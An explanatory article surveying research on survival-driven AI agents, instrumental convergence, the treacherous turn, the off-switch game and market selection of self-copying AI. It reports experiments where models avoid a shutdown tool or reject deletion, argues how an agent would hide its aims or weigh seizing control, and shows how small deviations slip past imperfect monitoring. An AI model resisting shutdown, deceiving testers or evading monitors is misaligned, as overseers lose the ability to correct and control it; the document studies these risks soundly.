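# Survival-driven AI agents and the displacement of people from work, decisions and computing resources

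## What a survival-driven AI agent is and what it could contest

A survival-driven AI agent is an AI system whose behaviour regularly works towards keeping it running. Programs stay in operation for different reasons. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in the role of a research assistant that is due to stop for a security update. A tool shows that stopping means permanent deletion and that nobody would be likely to notice if the assistant kept running, and the administrator leaves the decision to the assistant. The model writes that it will keep running in the background, and it never calls the shutdown tool. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program, runs an agent that has its own cryptocurrency wallet and must pay for its own servers. The agent stops when the balance reaches zero. A program that sets a shop's prices may stay in use because profits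 go up and the shop renews the licence every year. Nothing in that program represents its own future, and it would do nothing if the shop cancelled the licence.

The research assistant persists by leaving a tool alone, the Automaton agent by earning money, and the pricing program because a buyer keeps choosing it. Any of the three could also put somebody out of work. The concern in the literature is that AI agents, whether or not they seek their own survival, could push people out of paid work and decisions and leave them without access to computing power. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and about whether it would happen slowly or in one short episode.

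### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. The term has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that leading companies stress different things. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and choice of tools. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), but EU bodies use a working definition that is also based on sequences of actions across tools with little human involvement. Tools matter because a model that only produces text can at most ask people not to switch it off, as Zhang and colleagues observe, whereas an agent with a command line can act to prevent it.

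An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. Compute means the chips, electricity and machine time that AI needs to run.

Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as anything an agent does, for whatever reason, that prevents, delays or reverses its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. The definition excludes an agent that checks the facts before it shuts down or tries a legitimate smaller fix first. It also excludes a model that refuses to take part in the scenario or performs badly across the whole task.

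The definition leaves out feelings and intent for practical reasons. A model's written reasoning can differ from whatever produced its action. A model with tools can do real damage even if it is only playing a character with a survival instinct. Existing experiments also cannot establish what a model wants. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, concludes that they do not yet distinguish self-preservation in the service of a goal from simpler patterns triggered by a dramatic scenario.

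Some researchers define a survival-driven agent by its motive. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses an AI judge to assess whether a model's choice comes from a self-preservation "instinct", which the judge's instructions describe as a "core drive". The experiment prompts each model for both its superficial thoughts and its "true inner thoughts". But the model writes both on request, so it is hard to see how the inner thoughts could reveal a drive. The behavioural definition also has a drawback, because it groups an agent that delays a shutdown to finish a backup with one that objects to its own deletion. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by recording the reason an agent gives separately.

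### Where survival-directed behaviour comes from

*Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) uses the phrase "survival-driven" and contrasts agents designed to help humans with agents designed to survive. The survival-driven agents it describes own resources, look for energy and improve themselves. Such behaviour can also arise without deliberate design, and most researchers are probably more worried about that.

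An agent may keep itself running as a means to something else. Suppose an agent is told to complete a week-long data transfer and somebody schedules a shutdown for day three. Delaying the shutdown would let the agent finish the transfer, so self-preservation becomes an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to achieve another. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, regard this as the main reason to expect self-preservation in capable agents, since continued operation helps with almost any goal. Ordinary training may also contribute. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports a suggestion from Palisade, a research group that studies such behaviour, that training on mathematics and coding may teach models to get around obstacles because it mostly rewards correct final answers.

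AI agents can also acquire a drive to survive by imitating people. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and most of the people in it do not want to die. If a prompt resembles a story about a threatened computer, the model may continue it as a novelist would, by having the computer fight back. Bengio and colleagues worry that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation would be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

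A designer can also explicitly give an agent the goal of survival. Conway Research did so with Automaton, whose documentation includes the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". Bengio and colleagues list others who might do the same, including people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity and people who just want a more human-like companion.

Selection is the process by which variants that people or machines copy or keep more often come to make up more of a population, and it needs no goal. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of selection in which twenty agents, all built on the same language model, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. In one market, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency,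 earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) that it wrote. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent lost about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in its fifth round. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

By the last round, average token use had fallen to 160 and accuracy had dropped from 37% to 10%. The market did not penalise wrong answers. In a comparison population where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy if anything drifted upwards, so selection caused the drop. In eight of ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the payment rule.

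The market, though, favoured brevity. Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection can shape agents that seek nothing, but they do not show that it makes agents resist shutdown. The shop's pricing program is not survival-driven either, since it stays on the market because people buy it. It would become survival-driven only if, for example, versions that happened to make themselves hard to replace outlasted the others, until most programs on the market behaved that way.

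### What the "self" of an AI agent could be

In the arithmetic market, the underlying model never changed and individual agents came and went, while a line of prompts lasted. So it is not obvious what "survived". The same question arises for nearly every AI agent, because software can stop, restart, move and multiply in ways that a person cannot.

There are at least four candidates. The self could be one running process, which is to say the program as it executes on some machine right now. It could be the weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that any number of processes can load. It could be the memory in which an agent keeps its history and commitments. Or it could be a whole family of copies, modified versions and successors. The same event is fatal on one answer and trivial on another:

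| If the self is | The process stops, all files remain | A newer model of the same series takes over the memory, and the old weights are gone | One copy of many disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| one running process | it ends | it ends | it ends only if it was that copy |
| the weights | it continues | it ends | it continues |
| the memory | it continues | it continues, perhaps altered | it continues if the memory exists elsewhere |
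| the family | it continues | it continues | it continues |

Philosophers who write about what an AI agent is tend to favour something like the memory. Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. The running process is a poor candidate because several instances of a model may take part in a single conversation. Jonathan Birch, whose view Keeling and Street (2026) discuss, takes that as a reason to deny that there is any continuing mind. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, note that an agent may keep its individual history when the model underneath it changes. But the new model may use the same memories differently, which is why the table has "perhaps altered".

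A model that copies its weight file produces an exact duplicate. Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a population of exact duplicates cannot evolve because selection has no differences to work on. Variation has to come from retraining, further training of a copy, or edited prompts as in the arithmetic market. A family of identical copies is hard to eliminate, but it does not adapt by itself.

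An experiment by Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, suggests that teaching a model what its "I" refers to can change what it resists losing. They trained five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on short dialogues that said the model's "I" refers to one of five things: its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. The researchers then described a maintainer who proposes to end one of these things, and asked each model to approve or reject the plan. Models that had learned "I am my weights" rejected the deletion of the weights 45 percentage points more often than before. The equivalent rise was 52 points for the running process, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to losing the other four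 things mostly fell.

Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a model's deployment and handing its work to an identical copy elsewhere. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74% of answers, compared with 47% for untrained models and 11% for models trained to identify with the running process. The models whose "self" could exist in many places also approved plans to make further copies of themselves, with no benefit to the task, in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 15% for untrained models. All of these were multiple-choice answers to imagined situations, and no model had tools or acted on anything. If the pattern carries over to real agents, an agent that accepts shutdown calmly might have an idea of itself that favours making more copies, which would need more compute.

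### How work, authority and compute connect

Yang and Zhai write that survival-driven agents might compete with humans for economic opportunities, decision-making authority and computational resources. Displacement means people losing any of these to AI systems. Decision-making authority here means the effective power to settle a matter, as opposed to the formal right. A loan officer who signs whatever the software recommends still has the formal right but has lost most of the authority.

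Gaining any one of the three can help an agent gain the others. It can earn money from work and use the money to rent compute, which *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) treats as general-purpose hardware available on demand. Compute can in turn supply labour, because a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing resources, whereas a human expert takes years to train and can't be copied. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) regards this difference as a powerful reason for investors to prefer AI-driven businesses. AI systems also compete with one another for the same machines. In the economic model of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, if several systems need about the same amount of compute, only the most advanced stays in use.

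Those who do the work tend to gain authority too. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) predicts that people will delegate as much as they can to AI, including high-level decisions, because AI will be cheaper and more reliable than human labour. An AI that sets budgets would also decide who gets hired and how many servers to rent. Conway Research describes a small version of this chain for a single agent, in which compute costs money, earning money requires creating value, and creating value requires "write access to the real world", meaning permission to change things.

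For people, the chain can run in reverse. Someone who loses paid work has less money to bid for anything, including electricity and machine time, and a population that an economy no longer needs cannot bargain by withholding its labour. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the extreme case, an economy that AI systems could sustain and expand without humans. Humanity would then have lost its trade leverage over what those systems do.

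None of these links is automatic, and people probably disagree most about ownership. The shop's pricing program earns money, but the shop keeps it. The program cannot spend its earnings on servers, so the first link fails for the program, even though the shop's owner may grow richer and a human pricing analyst may be out of work. An agent with its own wallet can spend what it earns on servers.

### Gradual and abrupt displacement

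Gradual displacement happens in many small steps, none of which is a sudden loss of control. For example, a company might let an agent approve refunds up to $50, then up to $500, and later let it write the refund policy. After some years, the company could have no staff who remember how to handle refunds without it. In abrupt displacement, AI systems quickly take control that people cannot recover, for instance by locking operators out of data centres and payment systems over a weekend.

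The two paths differ in how people would lose control, but either could be irreversible. An abrupt loss of control could happen even if the technology improves gradually. Bengio and colleagues, who take the abrupt scenario seriously, doubt that AI will reach human level at a definite moment, and expect dangerous capabilities such as hacking and persuasion to improve steadily.

The debate includes five positions. Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a goal of self-preservation would have reason to hide that goal while it was weak and to take control once people could no longer stop it. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, competition between companies and between states will favour the AI agents that are best at propagating themselves, whatever their developers intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* holds that market incentives alone could gradually shift labour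 and investment to AI, without any AI seeking that result. Yang and Zhai expect most agents to remain proxies for their owners, because designs that put survival first offer buyers little benefit and considerable risk. A fifth group would give AI agents property and legal standing, arguing that an agent with lawful earnings to lose has a reason to trade with people. Bengio and colleagues expect such bargains to last only while neither side is sure of winning a conflict.

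## The case that self-preserving AI would seize control abruptly

The argument that AI would seize control abruptly starts with agents that have ordinary goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. The main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's presentation of the paper, is a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own standard almost anything that keeps it on is an improvement. Omohundro also expects it to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, because more resources help with almost any goal.

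The same reasoning applies to retraining. Suppose an agent loves books and somebody plans to retrain it to burn them. After the change it would work against what it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different final goals converge on the same means.

People can interfere with all of these means, since they control the off switch, the training and the electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) apply this to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even without hating anyone, it would have uses for the world's resources that conflict with people's, and it would want to stop people from building a second superintelligence that it might have to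 share with or fight.

In this argument, an agent's own survival matters only as a means to its goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI that may not mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they trust the next system more.

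### Why a capable agent would hide its aims

An agent that reveals hostile aims while people can still switch it off will probably lose. Bostrom therefore describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. In his scenario, self-driving cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a new system in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and it behaves better the more capable it becomes, so they release it, with fatal results. The system did behave well in the tests, but at that stage behaving well was also the best strategy for a hostile AI.

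The turn can happen without a long-standing plot. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and it keeps the idea to itself until nobody can stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give further reasons to expect the final stage to be quick. A plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century, and an agent that controls everything directly does not depend on anyone else's decisions. They expect a superintelligence to avoid suspicion, run hidden copies of itself, build its own supply chains and then remove people's ability to interfere. On this view, AI could take over much paid work over many years without incident, and people could infer little from those years about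 what would come next.

It is hard to see how a developer could test for this. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another of the book's supplements, compares such a test to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. A developer could try to convince an AI that it had a real opportunity to take over, but an AI that fell for the trick would be less capable than one that could actually take over.

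This is why good behaviour does not prove that an AI is safe. It isn't evidence of danger either, because a harmless AI would behave just as well. So the case must depend on the reasons for expecting dangerous aims.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of the argument mathematically. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

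Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from there on, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent gets it whatever it does. E is the average over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state leads only to itself, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can pick the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. If it could choose among ten states, the average would be 10/11.

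The theorem works by counting. If an agent must pick one of three states to remain in forever, and one of them is shutdown, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and an optimal agent avoids it in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, an optimal agent would avoid it under 99% of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a large class of environments, including many in which somebody can shut the agent down.

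Turner and colleagues' proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally, and it does not model training. They leave the step from optimal policies to trained systems to later work. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about any particular agent by counting reward functions. A man who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would become a robber if the values he places on those two acts were swapped. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. This doesn't make him any more likely to rob her, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training, though imperfect, does not assign an agent's values at random either.

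Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A designer could then neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because any clever agent would see that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

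Thorstad objects more broadly that defenders of instrumental convergence are too quick to assume an agent will pursue whatever is useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An abrupt takeover requires an agent that cares so little about anything else that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to gain power.

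Omohundro could agree with much of this, since the drives he describes are tendencies that other values can counteract. He and Thorstad would then disagree about how reliably training produces those values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic, partly because GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everybody tumours to cure cancer faster. That is weak evidence, because a model hiding its aims would give the same answer.

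Some convergence seems to survive the criticism. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. The second tendency gives them a reason to resist retraining, but that is far from a reason to take over the world. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

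### The off-switch game

A designer can also give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever its human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and leaving the human free to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers, a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops the robot when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains by deferring because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot does not.

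This advantage can disappear if the robot is very sure of the action's value and the human makes mistakes. If the robot is certain the action is worth +10 and the human wrongly stops it 10% of the time, the robot gets 9 on average by deferring and 10 by acting at once. As the robot's confidence rises, fewer human mistakes are enough to make deferring the worse choice. The table assumes that the human errs equally often about good and bad actions.

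| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 (otherwise −20) | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which acting at once beats deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reviews an analysis by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also found that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain about what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game, in which the human first communicates a preference and the robot estimates the human's values from it. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone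 only if it is uncertain.

However, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, the robot in these games has no interests that conflict with the human's. The chess robot knows that it wants to play chess, and a human's wish to turn it off gives it no information about how to play more. The off-switch game therefore describes a way to build a safer agent but doesn't show whether developers can build one.

### When a threatened agent would attempt a seizure

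An agent at the opposite extreme cares only about continuing to exist. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt to seize control succeeds, and let *q* be the chance that the agent survives if it complies. If a failed attempt ends in deletion, the agent attempts a seizure whenever *p* is greater than *q*.

Suppose a developer announces that it will delete the agent. The agent has a 5% chance of seizing control and a 2% chance of surviving if it complies, perhaps because the developer might change its mind. The agent therefore tries to seize control, even though it will probably fail. If the developer only plans to restrict the agent's internet access, the chance of seizing control may still be 5%, but the chance of surviving by complying could be 95%, so the agent complies.

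The value of *q* depends on what the agent counts as itself. If the developer plans to delete one running process and start an identical copy elsewhere, *q* is close to 0 for an agent that identifies with the process and close to 1 for an agent that identifies with its weights.

An agent that wants more than survival also has to weigh how much it would achieve in each case. Suppose it would achieve 100 units of its goal after a successful seizure, 60 if it complied and survived, and nothing otherwise. With a 5% chance of seizing control and a 95% chance of surviving under the restriction if it complies, it can expect 0.05 × 100 = 5 units from a seizure and 0.95 × 60 = 57 from complying, so it complies. If the restriction were so tight that the agent could achieve only one unit by complying, it would expect 0.95 units from complying and would attempt a seizure instead. An agent with large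 ambitions can therefore be more dangerous than one that only wants to survive. This is why some researchers would rather offer AI agents lawful gains from trade.

These numbers also make it harder to claim that people would get no warning. An agent under threat may try to seize control even when its odds are poor, and most such attempts would fail in public view. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might be forced to act prematurely if it expected rival superintelligences. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an AI that tries at 10% odds because it expects stronger AIs to arrive later. But a failed attempt by a weak AI might not be much use as a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models have already tried to escape in laboratory tests and that the response was "a collective shrug". They think a true superintelligence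 would not fail, which amounts to putting *p* close to 1. A Lawfare review of their book counts this among the questions they have not settled. The chance of success will in any case change as AI and people's defences develop.

### Goals with limits

A chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible always has a use for more time, but one whose only goal is to win tonight's game loses nothing if somebody turns it off tomorrow. The planning horizon also matters in the mathematics of Turner and colleagues. If an agent looks only one step ahead, receives random rewards and can move to three states, one of which is shutdown, then shutdown is its best choice a third of the time, the same share as each alternative.

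Gans (2018) recounts a reply by Bostrom in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it might keep counting forever and use more and more resources. This argument works only if counting does not set back the AI's goals at all. Once the AI is 99.9999% sure, another count can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million, so even a tiny setback to its goals would make it stop.

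The argument for a seizure is much stronger for agents whose goals have no end date and no point at which they have enough. Companies want agents that can work on long projects, and an agent halfway through a week-long data transfer has a reason to avoid a shutdown on day three. But its goal ends on day seven, and taking over the world would be a very indirect way to finish the transfer, so it has little reason to try.

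### Would an AI build a stronger AI?

A takeover may require an AI much more powerful than the one that first wants to take over. The economist Joshua Gans argues that this requirement could prevent the takeover. In his model of a "jungle" economy, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker agent owns. If an AI is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them.

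A new paperclip-making AI has no such strength, however. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem as humans, because the power-seeking AI would have different interests, want more resources than the paperclip AI could spare and be strong enough to take them. A superintelligent paperclip AI would foresee that it would lose everything and make no paperclips, so it would refuse to switch on the power-seeking AI. It would still employ research AIs, because they could not take its resources, and it would get what it needed through voluntary trade.

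Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could solve the problem by giving the new AI it creates the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. The new AI could never be sure that it had gathered enough power, and switching itself off would be irreversible. It would therefore probably keep gathering power and use up resources that the paperclip AI wanted.

The weak point in Gans's argument is the assumption that self-improvement requires a separate AI with a different goal. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself while committing to its original goals, and leaves open whether it can. Omohundro expects AI systems to modify themselves, but very carefully, because a change could alter their goals. An AI might also gain strength by running copies of itself on more machines. These copies would have little to fight about if they all wanted paperclips, but they would be rivals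 if each wanted only its own survival.

Even a cautious AI cannot stop people from building something stronger. If a competing company is about to switch on a more powerful system with other goals, the paperclip AI may lose its resources whether or not it builds anything itself. Waiting would then be unsafe, and the AI might do better to take the risk that Gans expects it to avoid.

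## The case that market competition favours AI that promotes itself

If every company expects a rival to deploy a stronger AI, the outcome may depend more on which AIs spread than on any one AI's goals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Even if some developers build unselfish agents, he expects the selfish ones to outcompete them.

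He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system's own information spread, often at others' expense, whatever the intent. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often selfish in this sense. The shop's pricing program could therefore count as selfish even though it has no goals. This broad definition makes his conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. He would need further argument to show that AI agents that spread will also deceive people or resist being switched off.

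### From variation to selfishness

The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of agent. New agents will resemble old ones because developers reuse designs and data and imitate successful rivals. Customers will adopt some agents more than others.

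This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the conditions are easy to meet. One of his own examples is the web browser, where decades of selection mostly produced better browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for browsers that worked better, and Microsoft eventually built a browser on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

Hendrycks argues that competition leads selection to favour harmful traits. He imagines companies that check their agents' work carefully at first, stop checking after months without an error, and later give the agents open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind those that don't. In another of his examples, one company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better in general because it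 has more options.

He expects several traits to spread this way: appearing useful, deceiving people, gathering power and avoiding deactivation. Suppose a company has one AI that is easy to turn off and another that is built into all its daily operations. When budgets are tight, the company cuts the first. An agent could protect itself by persuading its operators that a convenient off switch makes it less reliable.

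But extra options only help if the gains from using them exceed the penalties. A company whose agent commits fraud may lose its customers or end up in court. As historical evidence, Hendrycks points out that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas today's language models learn abilities that their developers did not predict. This shows that developers have accepted less transparency in return for better performance, but not that they or their customers will accept agents that deceive them.

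| Step in the argument | How Hendrycks supports it |
|---|---|
| AI systems vary, resemble earlier ones and spread at different rates | Argued, with examples from existing software |
| Competition makes companies and states loosen their control | Argued from the history of AI, as a trend that could continue |
| Agents with weaker constraints do better | Mostly assumed, since it depends on how often wrongdoing is punished |
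| Nobody limits the competition | Assumed, though he accepts that unprecedented coordination could do so |
| AI eventually stops needing people | Assumed, from the expectation that AI will surpass people at everything |

### What buyers reward

In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy fell to 10% when agents paid for tokens. In a second market that differed only in its payment rule, tokens were free and agents lost 500 units of currency for each wrong answer. Accuracy there rose from 37% to 94%. The market that charged for tokens produced prompts such as "Silence is mandatory", while the one that fined mistakes produced "Double-check your calculations". Buyers who check the work can apparently select for good agents, but this leaves open what happens when checking is difficult.

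El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a case where the audience cannot easily check what it is told. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the researchers trained the model further on the winner. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. An AI judge found more false or harmful content after training in 18 of 20 comparisons.

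The percentage increases are large because the starting rates were low. The largest, 189%, was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. More deception also did not consistently accompany more wins. With the simpler method, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, yet its win rate against the untrained model was only 0.08 percentage points above 50%. Llama won more often on social media after training, while its disinformation fell. Training for approval can therefore make a model less honest as a side effect, but El and Zou do not show that dishonesty helped the models win.

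### An economy of machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a much bleaker result in a model without lying. In their model economy, hardware *H* and a fixed supply of electricity *E* produce an output *F*(*H*, *E*), which can become either goods for people or new hardware. Production uses up the old hardware, so some of the output has to replace it. People are best off when the amount left for them, *F*(*H*, *E*) − *H*, is as large as possible.

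As an illustration, suppose the economy's output is *F* = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*), a made-up formula in which *H* is the number of machines and *E* is the electricity supply, fixed at 100 units. With 100 machines, the economy produces 200 units of output. Replacing the machines uses 100 of those units, which leaves 100 for people, the most they can get. With 300 machines sharing the same electricity, output rises to 300, but replacing the machines uses all of it and people get nothing.

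Each machine contains an AI that divides the machine's output. An AI with parameter *h* puts the first *h* units into new machines and the rest into goods, and it installs its own software on every machine it builds. The owner decides only how much electricity the machine gets. In the illustration's efficient economy, a machine with *h* = 1 turns its two units of output into one copy of itself and one unit of goods. A machine with *h* = 1.1 produces 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods.

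Ely and Szentes then ask what happens if a few machines have slightly different software, perhaps because of an error during installation. These machines are too few at first to affect prices. Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if no such group of machines grows faster than the normal ones.

If buyers can read the software exactly, each kind of machine can have its own price, and machines that copy themselves too much can be worth nothing. The owner of a machine with *h* = 1.1 would have to pay for electricity to build 1.1 worthless copies before getting any goods. This loses money even if the machine is free, so the owner leaves it unplugged and the variant dies out. This is the idea behind Theorem 1, which proves that a stable and efficient equilibrium exists.

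Being able to read the software does not by itself make the economy stable, however. If all machines had the same price despite their different software, the economy could still be efficient, but an owner could sell an extra copy for as much as the goods it replaced and would have no reason to cut the electricity. For the economy to be stable, prices have to reflect the software, so that machines that copy themselves too much are worthless.

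If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines get the same price and electricity. A machine that makes 1.1 copies then outgrows one that makes a single copy, so the efficient economy is unstable.

### Why slightly imperfect monitoring fails

In the more realistic case, buyers see a noisy measurement of how many copies a machine made, with an error of at most *a*. Normal machines make one copy each, so their readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and buyers treat every reading in that range as normal. They can detect a machine that copies itself too much only when its reading is above 1 + *a*.

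Ely and Szentes consider the harshest possible penalty, in which the market destroys all the copies whenever a reading is too high. A machine with *h* slightly above 1 then leaves on average

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

surviving copies, where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*. Equation 9 in their paper gives the rate at which this number changes as *h* increases:

*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)

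The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from getting caught more often. The function *g* is the probability density of the error, meaning how common errors of a given size are. When *h* is close to 1, the first term is close to 1 because the machine almost always escapes detection. The second term is close to 0 because only an error near the top of the range would reveal such a small deviation, and such errors are extremely rare. The machine therefore always gains by copying a little too much.

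For illustration, suppose that the error can be up to 0.1 in either direction and becomes steadily rarer as it gets larger:

| Copies made | Chance of getting caught | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

A machine that makes 5% too many copies dies out, but one that makes 1% too many is one twenty-fifth as likely to be caught, and it spreads. If measurement improves, variants can still spread, but their excess has to be smaller.

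The economy that produces no goods for people, by contrast, is stable. In the illustration, 300 machines share the electricity and each has just enough to produce one unit of output, so no variant can make more than one copy. The prices of machines and electricity fall to zero, and the people who own them earn nothing. By Theorem 3, this is the only stable equilibrium if monitoring is even slightly imperfect.

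The proof depends on how errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume a continuous density, so errors become vanishingly rare towards the edge of the range. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally common, a machine that made 1.01 copies would get caught 5% of the time instead of 0.5%. It would leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average and die out.

### How long would it take?

The following illustration leaves out prices and detection. Suppose that a variant makes up 1% of all machines and copies itself 2% faster per period than the rest. The ratio of variants to normal machines starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 2% each period, so the variant reaches half of the population after about 232 periods. If it copies itself 10% faster, this takes about 48 periods.

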